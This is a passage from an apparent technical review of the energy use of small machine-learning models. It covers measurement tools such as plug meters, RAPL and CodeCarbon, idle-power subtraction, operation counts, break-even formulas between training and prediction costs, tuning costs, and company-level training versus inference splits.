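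In *Choosing to Be Green*, Cruciani and Verdecchia (2025) tested a simpler system, with a small decision tree in front of a neural network that reads handwritten digits. The tree classifies an image when its confidence is high enough and otherwise passes it to the network. The tree handled 65% of the images, but energy use fell by only 21%, perhaps because calling the network uses a fixed amount of energy regardless of how many images it receives. Accuracy fell from 98% to 92%.

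Measuring the trees in AgentStop separately would give a number close to zero and would not show why they are used. Cruz, Martínez-Fernández and colleagues (2025), in *Greening AI-enabled Systems with Software Engineering*, warn that a narrow focus on single models can hide what determines the energy use of the whole system. For small models like these, the useful comparison is between the system's energy use with and without them.

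### What ordinary developers can change

Verdecchia and colleagues make the argument about what developers can control most clearly in their spam study. Leading technology companies can invest in efficient hardware and clean electricity, which most organisations cannot afford, but any developer can trim a dataset. Training on fewer messages cut energy use by up to 62% for nearest neighbours and up to 92% for the random forest. With a fifth of the messages, the random forest's accuracy score dropped by less than 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. Keeping only the most informative columns saved up to 76% of the energy, usually with little or no loss of accuracy.

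Energy use also depends on the code. In *Green AI: Which Programming Language Consumes the Most?*, Marini, Pampaloni and colleagues (2025) tested seven classical algorithms in five programming languages. Energy use differed by a factor of up to 54 between languages, but they suspect that how an algorithm is written matters even more.

Developers need the right figures to use this control well. The S2 Group's *Choose an Energy Efficient Algorithm*, an entry in a catalogue from the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, advises data scientists to pick algorithms that use less energy. It files the advice under inference and gives nearest neighbours as an example, because they used much less energy than a random forest in the spam study. But that study was designed to measure training, when nearest neighbours use little energy. When Marini and colleagues measured prediction in Python, nearest neighbours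 used about twice as much energy as the random forest, so a developer who followed the example could use more electricity.

The argument has two other weaknesses. Cutting 92% from a two-joule training run saves less than two joules. Also, even if developers cannot change large models, they can decide whether to call one and how long a prompt to send, and they can use a program like AgentStop to end a run that is going badly.

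The best test of the argument from control would be to follow developers at work and see whether those shown energy figures change their models, and whether their employers' electricity use falls measurably as a result. The argument would be weak if developers ignored the figures or saved only a few joules. Verdecchia and colleagues expect developers to consider other models once they know the energy figures, but did not test this.

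### Whether the effort is better spent on large models

An hour spent measuring a spam filter could instead be spent measuring a large model such as Llama 3.1 405B. This is a strong objection to the argument that everyday models matter because there are so many of them, at least until somebody produces an inventory. It is a much weaker objection to the argument that small models can sometimes replace large ones, because the small model's figure is needed to work out how much of the large model's energy use is avoidable.

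Whether measuring small models takes time away from studying large ones depends on who is measuring. A developer at a bank cannot meter Google's servers, so time spent on the bank's own model takes nothing away from the study of Gemini. Research funders and regulators, however, do have to choose between the two. A legal duty to report the energy use of every small model would burden thousands of owners, many of whom could save only a few joules.

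Measuring small models takes little energy, though Lottick and colleagues worried that checking a model's energy use would itself use energy. The 6,300 runs by Marini and colleagues caused only about 43 grams of emissions, while the tests of 88 neural networks by Luccioni and colleagues caused 179 kilograms. The argument from substitution also doesn't depend on measuring every spam filter. Rough energy figures and careful accuracy figures for a few standard algorithms on each common task would provide most of the evidence needed.

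## How the energy of a small model is measured

Researchers measure or estimate a model's electricity use in four main ways: they put a meter at the plug, read counters built into the chips, run a program that combines those counters with estimates, or multiply a chip's rated power by the running time. In the table below, RAPL is the set of energy counters in Intel and many AMD processors, and NVML is the software that reads the sensors on NVIDIA's graphics cards. CodeCarbon is a free program that many Green AI studies use.

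| Method | What it counts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Plug meter | Everything the computer draws, including fans and losses in the power supply | Which program or part used the energy |
| RAPL | The processor, and memory on some machines | Disks, separate graphics cards, fans, power supply |
| NVML | The graphics card | Everything else, and some changes in power between samples |
| CodeCarbon | Processor, graphics card and memory (usually an estimate) | Disks, network, fans, power supply |
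| Rated power × time | One chip at an assumed load | How hard the chip really worked, and everything else |

### Meters, counters and estimates

Researchers usually treat the plug meter as the reference for the other methods because it measures the energy used by the whole computer. Fischer (2025), in *Ground-Truthing AI Energy Consumption*, pointed a camera at the display of a basic household meter, a kind that can cost less than €10. But a plug meter can be too slow for short runs. Rodriguez, Degioanni and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Energy Consumption of Machine Learning*, read a smart plug every two seconds. In one short experiment in *How to estimate carbon footprint when training deep learning models?* (2023), the meters on two of the machines took only one reading each. The meter in *Energy Efficiency of Training Neural Network Architectures* (2023) was faster and could take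 50 readings a second.

RAPL gives much finer measurements. The processor keeps a running total of its energy use in millionths of a joule and updates it about once a millisecond (Diamond and Stoico, *What Is the Cost of Energy Monitoring?*, 2026). A program reads the total before and after a run and subtracts. When Intel introduced RAPL in 2011, the chip calculated the total from its own activity, but later Intel chips measure power directly, according to *Strategies to Measure Energy Consumption Using RAPL During Workflow Execution* (2025). Manufacturers publish little about how the counters work. In *Dissecting the software-based measurement of CPU energy consumption*, Raffin and Trystram (2024) warn that many people use RAPL as a black box, which has led to mistakes in measuring tools.

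*Part-time Power Measurements* (2023) tested more than 70 NVIDIA graphics cards and found that the sensors on the A100 and H100, two chips common in data centres, sample power during only 25% of the running time. The card may draw very different power during the other 75%. This can distort a comparison between a neural network on a graphics card and a decision tree on an ordinary processor, because the error affects only the network.

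CodeCarbon reads these counters where it can. Where it can't, it estimates the processor's power from its rated power and how busy it is. According to CodeCarbon's *Methodology*, a page of the program's manual, the default estimate is:

power = rated power × (0.1 + 0.9 × load³)

The load is the share of the processor that is busy, from 0 to 1. If a small model keeps one core busy on an eight-core processor rated at 65 watts, the load is 0.125 and the formula gives 6.6 watts. It gives 6.5 watts for an idle processor, so the model adds only about 0.1 watts to the estimate. CodeCarbon can also estimate the power of a single program instead of the whole machine. It then multiplies rated power by load, which gives 8.1 watts for the same model. According to the manual, neither formula comes from measurements.

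The energy used by memory is usually estimated too. CodeCarbon currently assumes at least 10 watts for the memory of an ordinary PC, whatever the program does. This hardly matters for a large model on a 300-watt graphics card, but for a small model the assumed memory power could exceed all the power CodeCarbon measures.

The crudest method estimates energy from the chip's rated power, usually its "thermal design power", which is the heat that its cooling system must be able to remove. The simplest estimates multiply this power by the running time. Mavromatis, Katsaros and Khan (2024) note in *Computing Within Limits* that even scaling it by load oversimplifies, because modern chips slow down or switch off whole cores to save energy. When Rodriguez and colleagues trained neural networks on four tasks, only the estimate that assumed full load exceeded the plug meter's total for the whole computer.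 An estimate that used the measured load came much closer.

Fischer checked energy estimates from CodeCarbon and from rated power against plug meter readings for 30 image classifiers and 20 language models. CodeCarbon's estimates were consistently 20–30% too low. Estimates from rated power were up to 40% too high for small networks and up to 40% too low for large ones. When the image classifiers ran on the processor alone, the errors in joules were more than ten times larger for nearly all of them. This may be partly because the runs were slower and used more energy, so the percentage error did not necessarily grow tenfold. All of these models were neural networks on one workstation, but classical algorithms also run on the processor, so estimates for them may also be inaccurate.

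An error of 20–30% is tolerable when one model uses a hundred times as much energy as another, but it is a serious problem when two classical algorithms differ by 15%. The error partly cancels out if both models run on the same chip.

### Subtracting idle power

With a small model, most of what a plug meter records can be the computer's idle power. The usual correction subtracts it:

E = Σ (P_run − P_idle) × Δt

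P_run is the power during one sampling interval of the run, P_idle is the power of the same machine at rest, and Δt is the length of the interval. Both powers must come from the same tool, because tools disagree widely about what an idle computer draws. Rodriguez and colleagues left a desktop computer with two graphics cards idle for ten minutes and got these readings:

| Tool | Idle power (W) |
|---|---|
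| Plug meter | 66 |
| CodeCarbon | 52 |
| CarbonTracker | 28 |
| Eco2AI | 25 |
| Green Algorithms, using measured load | 2 |

CarbonTracker and Eco2AI try to measure only the program's share of the energy, while CodeCarbon by default counts the whole machine's. Unless the baseline power is subtracted, a model that adds 10 watts to this desktop would appear to draw 76 watts by the plug meter and 62 by CodeCarbon, even if both tools measured the extra 10 watts perfectly.

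Subtracting idle power can change a comparison considerably. Suppose that on the same desktop, gradient-boosted trees raise the power at the plug to 96 watts and a neural network raises it to 316 watts, each for 20 seconds. The totals are 1,920 and 6,320 joules, so the network uses 3.3 times as much energy. After subtracting the desktop's idle power of 66 watts, the totals are 600 and 5,000 joules, and the network uses 8.3 times as much.

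Both ratios are correct, but they measure different things. Subtracting idle power makes sense for a model on a laptop that would be on anyway, because it leaves only the electricity that the run added. It is misleading when the machine is on only for the model, as a fraud-detection server may be. If that server idled at 66 watts, it would use 1.58 kWh a day before scoring any payments. Scoring a million payments at one joule each would add 0.28 kWh, so subtracting idle power would leave out about 85% of the server's electricity use. Subtraction also leaves out the standby power of a graphics card bought only to run a neural network.

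Practical problems can also distort the measurement. Mavromatis and colleagues cite a variation of about 5 watts in readings from chip counters. That is trivial for a card drawing 300 watts, but it is half of what a model adds if it draws only 10 watts above idle. Their formula subtracts the idle energy of a fixed interval, which is correct only if that interval is as long as the run. Some parts of a computer also keep drawing extra power for a while after a program ends, so an idle reading taken too early will be too high. Chattaraj, Chimalakonda and colleagues (2025), in *Who Wins the Race?*, waited 30 seconds between runs for this reason.

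### When a run is too short to measure

CodeCarbon takes a reading every 15 seconds by default, which is long enough for 3,000 predictions of five milliseconds each. The interval matters less where the chip keeps a running total of its energy, because CodeCarbon calculates average power from the change in that total, which includes all the energy used between readings. Where CodeCarbon has to estimate power from load, it checks the load once a second, and a short run can easily fall between two checks.

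Even RAPL is too slow to measure a single prediction by a very small model. Chattaraj and colleagues used it to compare the programming languages Python and R on a server. In Python, a fitted logistic regression model took nine milliseconds and about 0.8 joules to make its predictions for a dataset of census records from 48,842 people. If it scored only the fifth of the records set aside for testing, each prediction took about one microsecond, so the counter would update roughly once every thousand predictions. Timing errors of up to a millisecond at the start and end of the batch could also shift its measured energy by 10% or more. In the study's least stable set of energy readings, also from logistic regression predictions, the standard deviation was more than one and a half times the average.

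Sampling faster is not an easy fix, because the measuring program also uses the processor. Diamond and Stoico set seven tools to take 1,000 readings a second and ran each 15 times alongside six standard calculations. On one calculation, CodeCarbon increased the median running time by 47%, from 265 to 389 seconds. With two simple tools they wrote themselves, the running time stayed close to the original. CodeCarbon was not designed for that rate, and they had to modify it to run so fast, so the result is not a criticism of its normal use. Mozilla warns in the manual for its own RAPL tool that readings at intervals below 50 milliseconds are likely to be inaccurate.

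The better remedy is to make the run longer. A researcher repeats the prediction thousands of times inside a single measurement and divides:

energy per prediction = (E_total − E_idle − E_loop) / N

N is the number of repetitions, and E_loop is the energy of the instructions that do the repeating. Suppose a prediction takes five milliseconds and raises power by 20 watts above idle. Repeating it 120,000 times takes ten minutes. CodeCarbon takes 40 readings in that time, and a smart plug that reads every two seconds takes 300. If the energy above idle is 12,000 joules and the loop uses almost none of it, each prediction used 0.1 joules. Diamond and Stoico used the same method to time single processor instructions, with 100,000 repetitions per run, and subtracted the time taken by a loop of the fastest instructions. Researchers who study graphics chips also lengthen their runs by several orders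 of magnitude to collect enough samples, according to *PowerSensor3* (2025).

Repeating the prediction within one measurement makes the run long enough for a slow tool to measure. Taking thirty separate measurements of a five-millisecond run averages out random noise, but each measurement is still too short for such a tool. Neither kind of repetition corrects a tool that always reads 25% too low. The repeated predictions should use different rows of data. If the computer scores the same payment 120,000 times, the data will probably stay in the processor's fastest memory, and the measured energy will be lower than in real use.

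### Five languages and seven algorithms

Marini and colleagues' study of programming languages is one of the most detailed measurements of classical algorithms, and it shows how much can go wrong in such measurements. They ran seven algorithms (nearest neighbours, a support vector machine, AdaBoost, a decision tree, logistic regression, naive Bayes and a random forest) in C++, Java, Python, MATLAB and R. AdaBoost is an early form of boosting, and naive Bayes combines the evidence from each column as if the columns were independent. They used three small datasets, of 150 iris flowers, 699 breast cancer cases and about 4,900 wines. Each model learned from 80% of the rows and made predictions for the rest.

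Marini and colleagues measured every combination 30 times with CodeCarbon on a computer with Apple's M2 chip and took the median. They measured only the code that trains or predicts, and left out loading the data, compiling the program and starting Java. The table gives the totals for all seven algorithms. The first two columns of figures are the printed values, which the paper labels as joules multiplied by 10⁷. The last two convert these values to joules, assuming the original unit was the kilowatt-hour.

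| Language | Training (printed) | Inference (printed) | Training if kWh (J) | Inference if kWh (J) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C++ | 37.08 | 4.75 | 13.3 | 1.7 |
| Java | 152.54 | 2.41 | 54.9 | 0.9 |
| MATLAB | 272.14 | 129.66 | 98.0 | 46.7 |
| Python | 578.78 | 84.58 | 208.4 | 30.4 |
| R | 1,401.23 | 96.02 | 504.4 | 34.6 |

In training, R used 37 times as much energy as C++. In inference, MATLAB used 54 times as much as Java (one passage of the paper lists R instead of MATLAB, but the table and the summary list MATLAB).

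These totals are less informative about the languages than they appear. Logistic regression took 71% of R's training energy. Without it, R would have used less than Python, and most of Python's total came from the support vector machine. Java used the least training energy on four of the seven algorithms, although C++ had the lowest total. The programs also differed in more than language. For example, Marini and colleagues used the XGBoost library for AdaBoost in C++, and XGBoost boosts trees in a different way. This is consistent with their suspicion that the code matters more than the language.

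The unit in the table is almost certainly wrong. If it were right, training a decision tree in Java on all three datasets would have used 0.33 × 10⁻⁷ joules. A chip drawing 10 watts uses that much in about three billionths of a second, or roughly ten clock cycles, which is too short for any computer to read thousands of rows, let alone build a tree from them.

The figures from Marini and colleagues are plausibly in kilowatt-hours, the unit CodeCarbon used then and still uses. They ran version 2.2.2. A log from version 2.2.3, published by the French computing laboratory LISN, shows memory drawing 47.13 watts for 1,636 seconds. That is about 77,100 joules, or 0.0214 kWh, and the log records the energy as 0.0214. If the figures are in kilowatt-hours, training logistic regression took 359 joules in R and 5.3 in Python. Chattaraj and colleagues, who had more data and a bigger machine, measured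 227 and 4.7 joules for the processor on the census records.

The paper's carbon figure also suggests that the energy values are in kilowatt-hours rather than joules. The medians, multiplied by 30 repetitions, come to about 0.008 units. On an average grid, that would cause three or four grams of emissions if the unit is the kilowatt-hour, and about a millionth of a gram if it is the joule. The paper reports 42.9 grams, which is much closer to the first estimate. Trial runs and the steps left out of the measurements might account for the remaining difference.

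This is an inference from the numbers, not a correction by Marini and colleagues. It doesn't change any of the ratios, because the same factor of 3.6 million applies to the whole table. But the Java results cast some doubt on the 54-fold ratio. All seven algorithms used nearly the same energy for inference in Java, between 0.33 and 0.36 in the printed units, although a random forest requires far more computation than naive Bayes. The readings may mostly reflect a fixed overhead from measuring Java code. If so, the models themselves used even less energy, and the true ratio is larger than 54.

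Dividing energy by time is a quick way to catch such errors in other papers too. Chattaraj and colleagues list 1,021 joules and 0.019 seconds for linear regression in Python on one dataset. That implies an average power of about 54,000 watts, far more than any single server could draw.

### What a fair comparison holds fixed

Two energy figures are comparable only if the models did the same task on the same data, split into the same training and test rows. The comparison must also include accuracy. In the tests by Mavromatis and colleagues, most image classifiers reached 87–91% accuracy, but LeNet, a very small one, reached only 68%, so its low energy use doesn't help anyone who needs 85%. A researcher can set a minimum accuracy and compare the energy of the models that reach it, or report both figures for every model, but Marini and colleagues measured only energy.

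The energy gap between two models can change with the hardware. Mavromatis and colleagues found that one larger network took about five times as long as LeNet on a computer with a powerful graphics card, and up to 26 times as long on a computer with a weaker one. Energy rose in proportion to time in their tests, so the energy ratio probably changed too. The simplest way to compare two models is to run both on one machine, but this can be unfair to a neural network if the machine has no graphics card. A second test, with each model on the hardware its owner would use, is therefore worthwhile.

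Batch size, the number of cases a model processes at once, should match the intended use. Fischer found that image classifiers used less energy per image in batches of 16 than in batches of four. A bank that rescores all its customers overnight can use large batches, but a fraud model has to score each payment as it arrives. If one model were measured in large batches and another on single cases, the difference in energy per case would mostly reflect batch size.

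The last choice is which phases to count: tuning, training, prediction, starting the program, loading the data and waiting. This choice can reverse a ranking. In Marini and colleagues' Python results, nearest neighbours used the least energy of the seven algorithms in training but the second most in prediction.

Researchers also need to state the unit of work they divided the energy by, such as one request or one training run. CodeCarbon's manual page *Output* describes a report that gives a score per unit of work, in the format of an international standard for software emissions. The program leaves the score blank until the user chooses the unit. Its ordinary results file doesn't record whether the processor's energy came from a counter or an estimate, so researchers have to report that themselves.

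## Training costs and prediction costs

In Marini and colleagues' Python tests, nearest neighbours used the least energy to train and nearly the most to predict. This is mostly due to how much arithmetic the algorithm does at each stage, which anyone can estimate from the size of the training table before measuring anything.

### Counting the operations

Suppose a dataset has n rows and d features, the columns that a model uses as inputs. Training may go through the dataset t times. A tree makes at most h comparisons to reach a prediction, a forest has b trees and tests m features at each split, and a neural network has w weights. The table below gives rough counts of operations, in comparisons for trees and forests and in multiply-adds (one multiplication followed by one addition) for the other models. The worked figures assume 100,000 rows and 50 features.

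| Algorithm | Training | One prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression (t = 100) | 2tnd = 1.0 × 10⁹ | d = 50 |
| Decision tree (h = 10) | hdn log₂ n ≈ 8.3 × 10⁸ | h = 10 |
| Random forest (b = 100, h = 10, m = 7) | bhmn log₂ n ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁰ | bh = 1,000 |
| Nearest neighbours, checking every row | almost none | nd = 5,000,000 |
| Neural network (t = 50) | 3tnw ≈ 1.18 × 10¹² | w = 78,592 |

The network has 50 inputs, two hidden layers of 256 units and one output, so it has 50 × 256 + 256 × 256 + 256 × 1 = 78,592 weights.

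Logistic regression uses each row twice per training pass, once to make a prediction and once to work out how to adjust the weights. A tree's training count assumes that the software sorts the rows by every feature at each level, and sorting n rows takes about n log₂ n comparisons. Many newer programs group the values into bins instead, which takes less work. Nearest neighbours subtracts, squares and adds once for each feature of every stored row, and these three steps together count here as one multiply-add. The number of neighbours hardly affects the count, because the computer measures each distance once and keeps the closest few.

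The network's factor of three comes from the backward pass, which takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass because the computer calculates both how to change each layer's weights and how much error to pass back to the layer before. The same factor explains the six operations per parameter in the usual estimate for training language models, which *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (2026) also uses. The six operations are three multiply-adds, each consisting of one multiplication and one addition.

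Training the network takes about 1.18 × 10¹² multiply-adds, while nearest neighbours needs almost no computation before its first prediction. Each prediction then takes 78,592 multiply-adds with the network and 5,000,000 with nearest neighbours, a difference of 4,921,408. After about 240,000 predictions (1.18 × 10¹² ÷ 4,921,408), nearest neighbours has used more arithmetic in total than the network. A card company that scores a million payments a day would reach that number in under six hours. A clinic that scores 100 patients a day would need more than six years, and would probably have replaced the model by then.

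Logistic regression and the tree each need less arithmetic than the network for both training and prediction, so the network needs more in total however many predictions the models make. Only better accuracy could justify the extra arithmetic.

### How an index changes the count

The k-d tree, a common index for nearest-neighbour search, splits the rows in half at the middle value of one feature, splits each half on another feature, and continues until every box holds only a few rows. To classify a new case, the computer finds the box that contains it and measures the distances to the rows inside. It can then ignore any box whose nearest edge is farther away than the neighbours it has already found.

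With a handful of features, an index that groups the table's rows into boxes leaves very few rows to check, and the work per prediction grows roughly with log n instead of n, where n is the number of rows. With 50 features, a case's nearest and farthest rows are often at similar distances, so the computer can rule out few boxes and checks most of the table. Approximate indexes avoid this by skipping unpromising boxes, but they may miss a true nearest neighbour.

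If an index reduced the search to 5% of the rows, each prediction would need 250,000 multiply-adds, and nearest neighbours would use more arithmetic in total than the network only after about 6.9 million predictions. If it reduced the search to fewer than 1,572 rows, or about 1.6% of the table, nearest neighbours would need less arithmetic than the network for each prediction as well as for training, so its total would always be lower. These figures leave out the work of building and searching the index, which is small compared with training the network. A break-even point calculated for the simplest version of an algorithm may therefore be very different from the one for the version a company runs.

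### Why operations are not energy

To turn a count into joules, an analyst divides it by the number of useful operations that the hardware performs per joule. *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* calls this number η:

E = operations / η

If we assume a round figure of a billion multiply-adds per joule for an ordinary processor, training the network would take about 1,180 joules, or 0.33 watt-hours, slightly more than the median Gemini prompt uses. One nearest-neighbour prediction would take 0.005 joules. The value of η varies with the algorithm, the machine and the software, so the same number of multiply-adds can take very different amounts of energy.

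Memory is one reason. Abdel Magid, Petrini and Dezfouli (2019) point out in *Image Classification on IoT Edge Devices* that a multiply-add can require up to three memory reads and one write if the processor reuses no data. In the example above, the stored table takes up 20 megabytes at four bytes per number, and nearest neighbours has to read all of it for each prediction. The network's weights take up only 0.3 megabytes and can stay in the processor's fast memory. If this made each nearest-neighbour operation use twice as much energy, the break-even point would fall from 240,000 predictions to about 119,000. Scoring many cases at once would narrow the gap, because the processor could read each stored row once and use it for several cases.

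Software overhead matters most for the smallest models. A modern processor can do 50 multiply-adds in well under a microsecond, but calling a Python function, checking the input and copying it can take a hundred times as long. The network needs about 1,570 times as many multiply-adds per prediction as logistic regression, but the difference in energy could be much smaller if a program scores one case at a time.

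Hardware that sits partly idle also lowers η, because the idle part draws power without doing useful work. Abdel Magid and colleagues ran nearest neighbours on one core and then on all four cores of the same small computer. With four cores, the run took 70% less time and 63% less energy for the same arithmetic. They also report a 60% energy saving for logistic regression, but its running time fell by only about 43%. That would mean the computer drew less power with four busy cores than with one, so the 60% figure is harder to trust.

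Operation counts track energy use least closely across different kinds of hardware. Patterson and colleagues found that machine learning made up 70–80% of the arithmetic at Google in 2019–2021 but only 10–15% of the company's energy use. Most of the machine learning ran on specialised chips that do a lot of arithmetic per joule, whereas much of Google's other computing involves storing and moving data. Software settings also affect energy use. *Great Power, Great Responsibility* (2022) reports that limiting the power of graphics chips saved energy on BERT, noticeably more in inference than in training.

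Operation counts are still useful for comparing similar models on one machine. Mavromatis and colleagues conclude from their 16 image networks that a network's characteristics can predict its energy use accurately. Operation counts are much less reliable for comparing a decision tree on an ordinary processor with a neural network on a graphics chip. *Where Do the Joules Go?* (2026) attributes the energy use of large models to computation, memory, how busy the hardware is, and the demands of the application, such as how quickly an answer must arrive. The same factors should explain the energy use of small models, though software overhead probably matters more for them.

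### The break-even formula

Counting tuning separately from later training runs gives a model's lifetime energy as

E(life) = E(tuning) + R × E(training) + N × E(prediction)

R is the number of times the owner trains the model after tuning it, and N is the number of predictions. Now take two models that do the same job about equally well. Model A is cheap to train but costly to use, and model B is the reverse. Write F for each model's energy before any predictions, so that F = E(tuning) + R × E(training), and e for its energy per prediction. The two models have used the same amount when

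F(A) + N × e(A) = F(B) + N × e(B)

Solving for N gives the break-even point:

N* = (F(B) − F(A)) / (e(A) − e(B))

Beyond N* predictions, model B uses less energy in total. If one model needs less energy both to prepare and to use, as logistic regression does in the example, there is no break-even point.

Retraining can greatly raise the break-even point. If a company tries 20 settings for the network and then retrains it weekly for a year, it does 72 training runs, or about 8.5 × 10¹³ multiply-adds. Nearest neighbours only has to store the new rows, and choosing its number of neighbours would add about a thousandth of that amount. The break-even point rises from 240,000 predictions to about 17 million a year, or 47,000 a day. A company with 20,000 cases a day would therefore do less arithmetic with nearest neighbours, although the network would need less if it were trained only once.

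If both models run on the same server and it stays on all day, its idle energy is the same for both and does not affect N*. Where idle energy makes up most of the total, as on the fraud-detection server described earlier, choosing the model with fewer operations would save very little energy unless the owner could then use a smaller server or switch one off.

*An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* uses a related idea, the "inference crossover point", when a model has used as much energy for predictions as it did for training. In multiply-adds, the network in the example reaches it after 3tnw / w = 3tn predictions, or 15 million. The number of weights cancels out, so a network ten times as large would reach it after the same number of predictions. The crossover point shows whether to focus on training or prediction for one model, but a company choosing between two models needs N*. Researchers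 have also measured a break-even point between two recommender systems.

In some newer methods, prediction again takes a larger share of the energy. For example, a tabular foundation model is a neural network trained in advance on many tables, and it predicts on a new table without being fitted to it.

### A test on a Raspberry Pi

In a 2019 study, Abdel Magid and colleagues measured the trade-off directly on a Raspberry Pi 3, a computer the size of a bank card that cost about $30, and on a slower board, the BeagleBone Black. They ran logistic regression, nearest neighbours and a support vector machine on five collections of images, including handwritten digits, clothes, faces and chest X-rays. They varied the number of images from 300 to 1,500 and the resolution from 17 × 17 to 28 × 28 pixels, and repeated every test five times. The learning program switched the power meter on and off, so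 they could measure training and prediction separately.

| Algorithm | Training on the Raspberry Pi (J) | Training on the BeagleBone (J) |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | up to about 450 | up to about 1,400 |
| Support vector machine | 100 | 450 |
| Nearest neighbours | 2 | 9 |

Logistic regression used the most energy in training but the least in prediction. Its basic version can only separate two classes, so the software trained ten models, one for each kind of clothing. Prediction only requires running the ten models and taking the highest score. Nearest neighbours with 1,500 stored images would need 150 times as many multiply-adds, because it compares the new image with 1,500 others instead of ten sets of weights.

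The result therefore doesn't carry over directly to fraud detection, which has two classes. The training energy of logistic regression dropped sharply on the chest X-rays, which also have two. The collections were also tiny, and a bank's payment table could easily have a thousand times as many rows. At that size, the gap between the two algorithms in prediction would be much wider if nearest neighbours still checked every row.

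The tests also show that operation counts predict energy use fairly well on one machine. Increasing the image size from 17 × 17 to 28 × 28 pixels multiplied the number of features by 2.7 and average energy use on the Raspberry Pi by about 3.1. For nearest neighbours, the energy used in the whole prediction phase rose with the square of the number of images. This also matches the operation count, because the training and test sets grew together, so the computer had more images to classify and more stored images to compare each one with. The higher resolution used more energy but rarely improved accuracy.

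### The cost of tuning

A search over settings uses roughly the energy of one training run multiplied by the number of settings tried and the number of data splits. Mavromatis and colleagues write that poor tuning can multiply energy use by up to 2,000 for language models, or up to 3,000 for one based on the Transformer. These figures seem to go back to Strubell and colleagues, who compared a single training run with a whole development project and with an architecture search. The figures don't measure how much energy a badly tuned model wastes, and the 3,000 figure rests on an estimate that later proved 88 times too high. For an everyday model, a search probably uses tens to low hundreds of times the energy of one training run.

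Companies increasingly use automated machine learning (AutoML), software that tries many combinations of algorithms, settings and ways of preparing the data, then keeps the best. *Towards Green Automated Machine Learning* (2021) notes that critics object to the resources used by these searches and by the large experiments that researchers run to compare search methods.

*AutoML Benchmark with shorter time constraints and early stopping* (2025) shows how large those experiments are. Testing one search method on the standard benchmark takes about 40,000 processor-core hours:

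104 datasets × 10 splits × 8 cores × (1 + 4) hours = 41,600 core-hours

At an assumed 10 watts per core, that is about 416 kWh. A company tuning one model on one table would use far less. A one-hour search on eight cores would use 0.08 kWh, and a four-hour search would use 0.32 kWh.

The one-hour limit was the default in many of these programs. The benchmark used it, along with a four-hour limit, because it seemed practical. A program that searches until its time runs out uses energy for the full hour, even if it finds a good model in the first five minutes. The energy used for tuning then depends more on the user's time limit than on the choice of algorithm. Early stopping, which ends the search when the results stop improving, could save much of this energy.

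A longer search may still save energy overall if it finds a model that uses less energy per prediction. Someone who tunes a random forest for accuracy alone might choose 500 trees instead of 100 for a tiny improvement, and every prediction would need five times as many comparisons. Neutatz, Lindauer and Abedjan (2025), in *How Green is AutoML for Tabular Data?*, therefore add up the energy used to develop the search system, run it, and make predictions with the model it finds.

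Settings can also affect how much energy training uses. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Adjusting Hyperparameters Lead to Green Deep Learning*, altered the settings of five image networks and trained 375 versions. Some used less energy than the originals with similar or better accuracy. In one example, lowering the learning rate, which controls how far each step changes the weights, saved about 1.6 kilojoules on average. It isn't obvious why, since the learning rate doesn't change the amount of arithmetic in a pass.

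Finding such a setting also uses energy. If a search takes 20 training runs and finds a setting that cuts the energy use of each later run by 5%, it takes 20 / 0.05 = 400 later runs to save as much energy as the search used. That is almost eight years if the owner retrains the model every week, or about 17 days if the owner retrains it every hour.

### What whole companies report

*Sustainable AI* (Wu, Raghavendra and colleagues, 2021) roughly divides the power capacity of Facebook's AI machines into 10% for experiments, 20% for training and 70% for inference. The 2022 conference version repeats these figures under the company's new name, Meta. They are widely repeated as a split of AI computing, and Mavromatis and colleagues cite them as evidence about computing cycles. But power capacity is how much power the machines could draw, not how much arithmetic they did or how much energy they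 used. A company may keep many machines ready for busy hours, and these count in full towards capacity even when they are nearly idle.

In the same paper, Wu and colleagues report quite different figures for individual models. For five recommendation models, training and inference caused about equal emissions. For a translation model, inference caused 65% and training 35%. One of the recommendation models used 40% of its energy on inference, 29% on experiments and training, and 31% on storing and preparing data, which operation counts leave out.

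These six models handled the vast majority of Meta's inference computing, yet perhaps only the translation model comes close to 70%. Spare capacity for busy hours may explain some of the difference. Retraining frequency must also matter, since Meta retrained its translation models every week and the models behind its search service every hour, which is 168 times as often.

Google's figures are more useful for comparing energy use. Patterson and colleagues measured the energy Google used for machine learning during one week of April in 2019, 2020 and 2021. Each time, about three fifths went to inference and two fifths to training. The figures cover research and testing as well as finished products. But they leave out training on ordinary processors, because Patterson and colleagues judged the amount insignificant, so the training share would not include any classical models that Google trained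 on such processors.

Some estimates of inference's share are higher. *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* repeats the industry figure of 80–90% of computing, and *Great Power, Great Responsibility* traces estimates of 80% or more to NVIDIA and Amazon in 2019. *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models for Reducing Uncertainty* (2025) finds that earlier estimates of energy use range from 35% to 60%, all made before the public took up language models. It also cites a projection by Schneider Electric, a maker of electrical equipment, that inference will account for 85% of AI's computing load by 2028.

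Newer company figures are mostly about money. The research group Epoch AI used press reports to estimate OpenAI's 2024 spending on computing. It later did the same for Anthropic, and used public filings for two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. The table lists these figures alongside the older ones.

| Company and period | What the split measures | Inference share |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook, about 2021 | Power capacity | 70% |
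| Google, 2019–2021 | Energy | about 60% |
| OpenAI, 2024 | Computing costs | 26% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Computing costs | 40% |
| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | Computing costs | 21% |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | Computing costs | 5% |

OpenAI also seems to have spent more on training than on inference in 2025. TechSpot reports that its research and development cost $19.18 billion, while its cost of revenue, which probably consists largely of inference, was $7.5 billion. The comparison is rough because research spending includes salaries.

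Spending is a poor measure of energy use, because the price of an hour on a chip covers much more than electricity. OpenAI's figure also leaves out the computing that Microsoft pays for when it runs OpenAI's models in its own products. Still, these figures suggest that inference does not dominate everywhere. A young company with few customers and an ambitious research programme can spend nearly everything on development, as Z.ai did, and inference's share of its spending will rise if it gains more customers.

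A company's split between training and inference is even less informative about a single model, because it mixes heavily used models with little-used ones and includes experiments that never led to a product. For the bank in the earlier example, which repeats its XGBoost search every week, inference would take 73% of the model's energy at a million payments a day but less than 3% at ten thousand. The bank could save the most energy at the higher volume by using less energy per prediction, and at the lower volume by searching less often.

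## Energy and accuracy on tables of data

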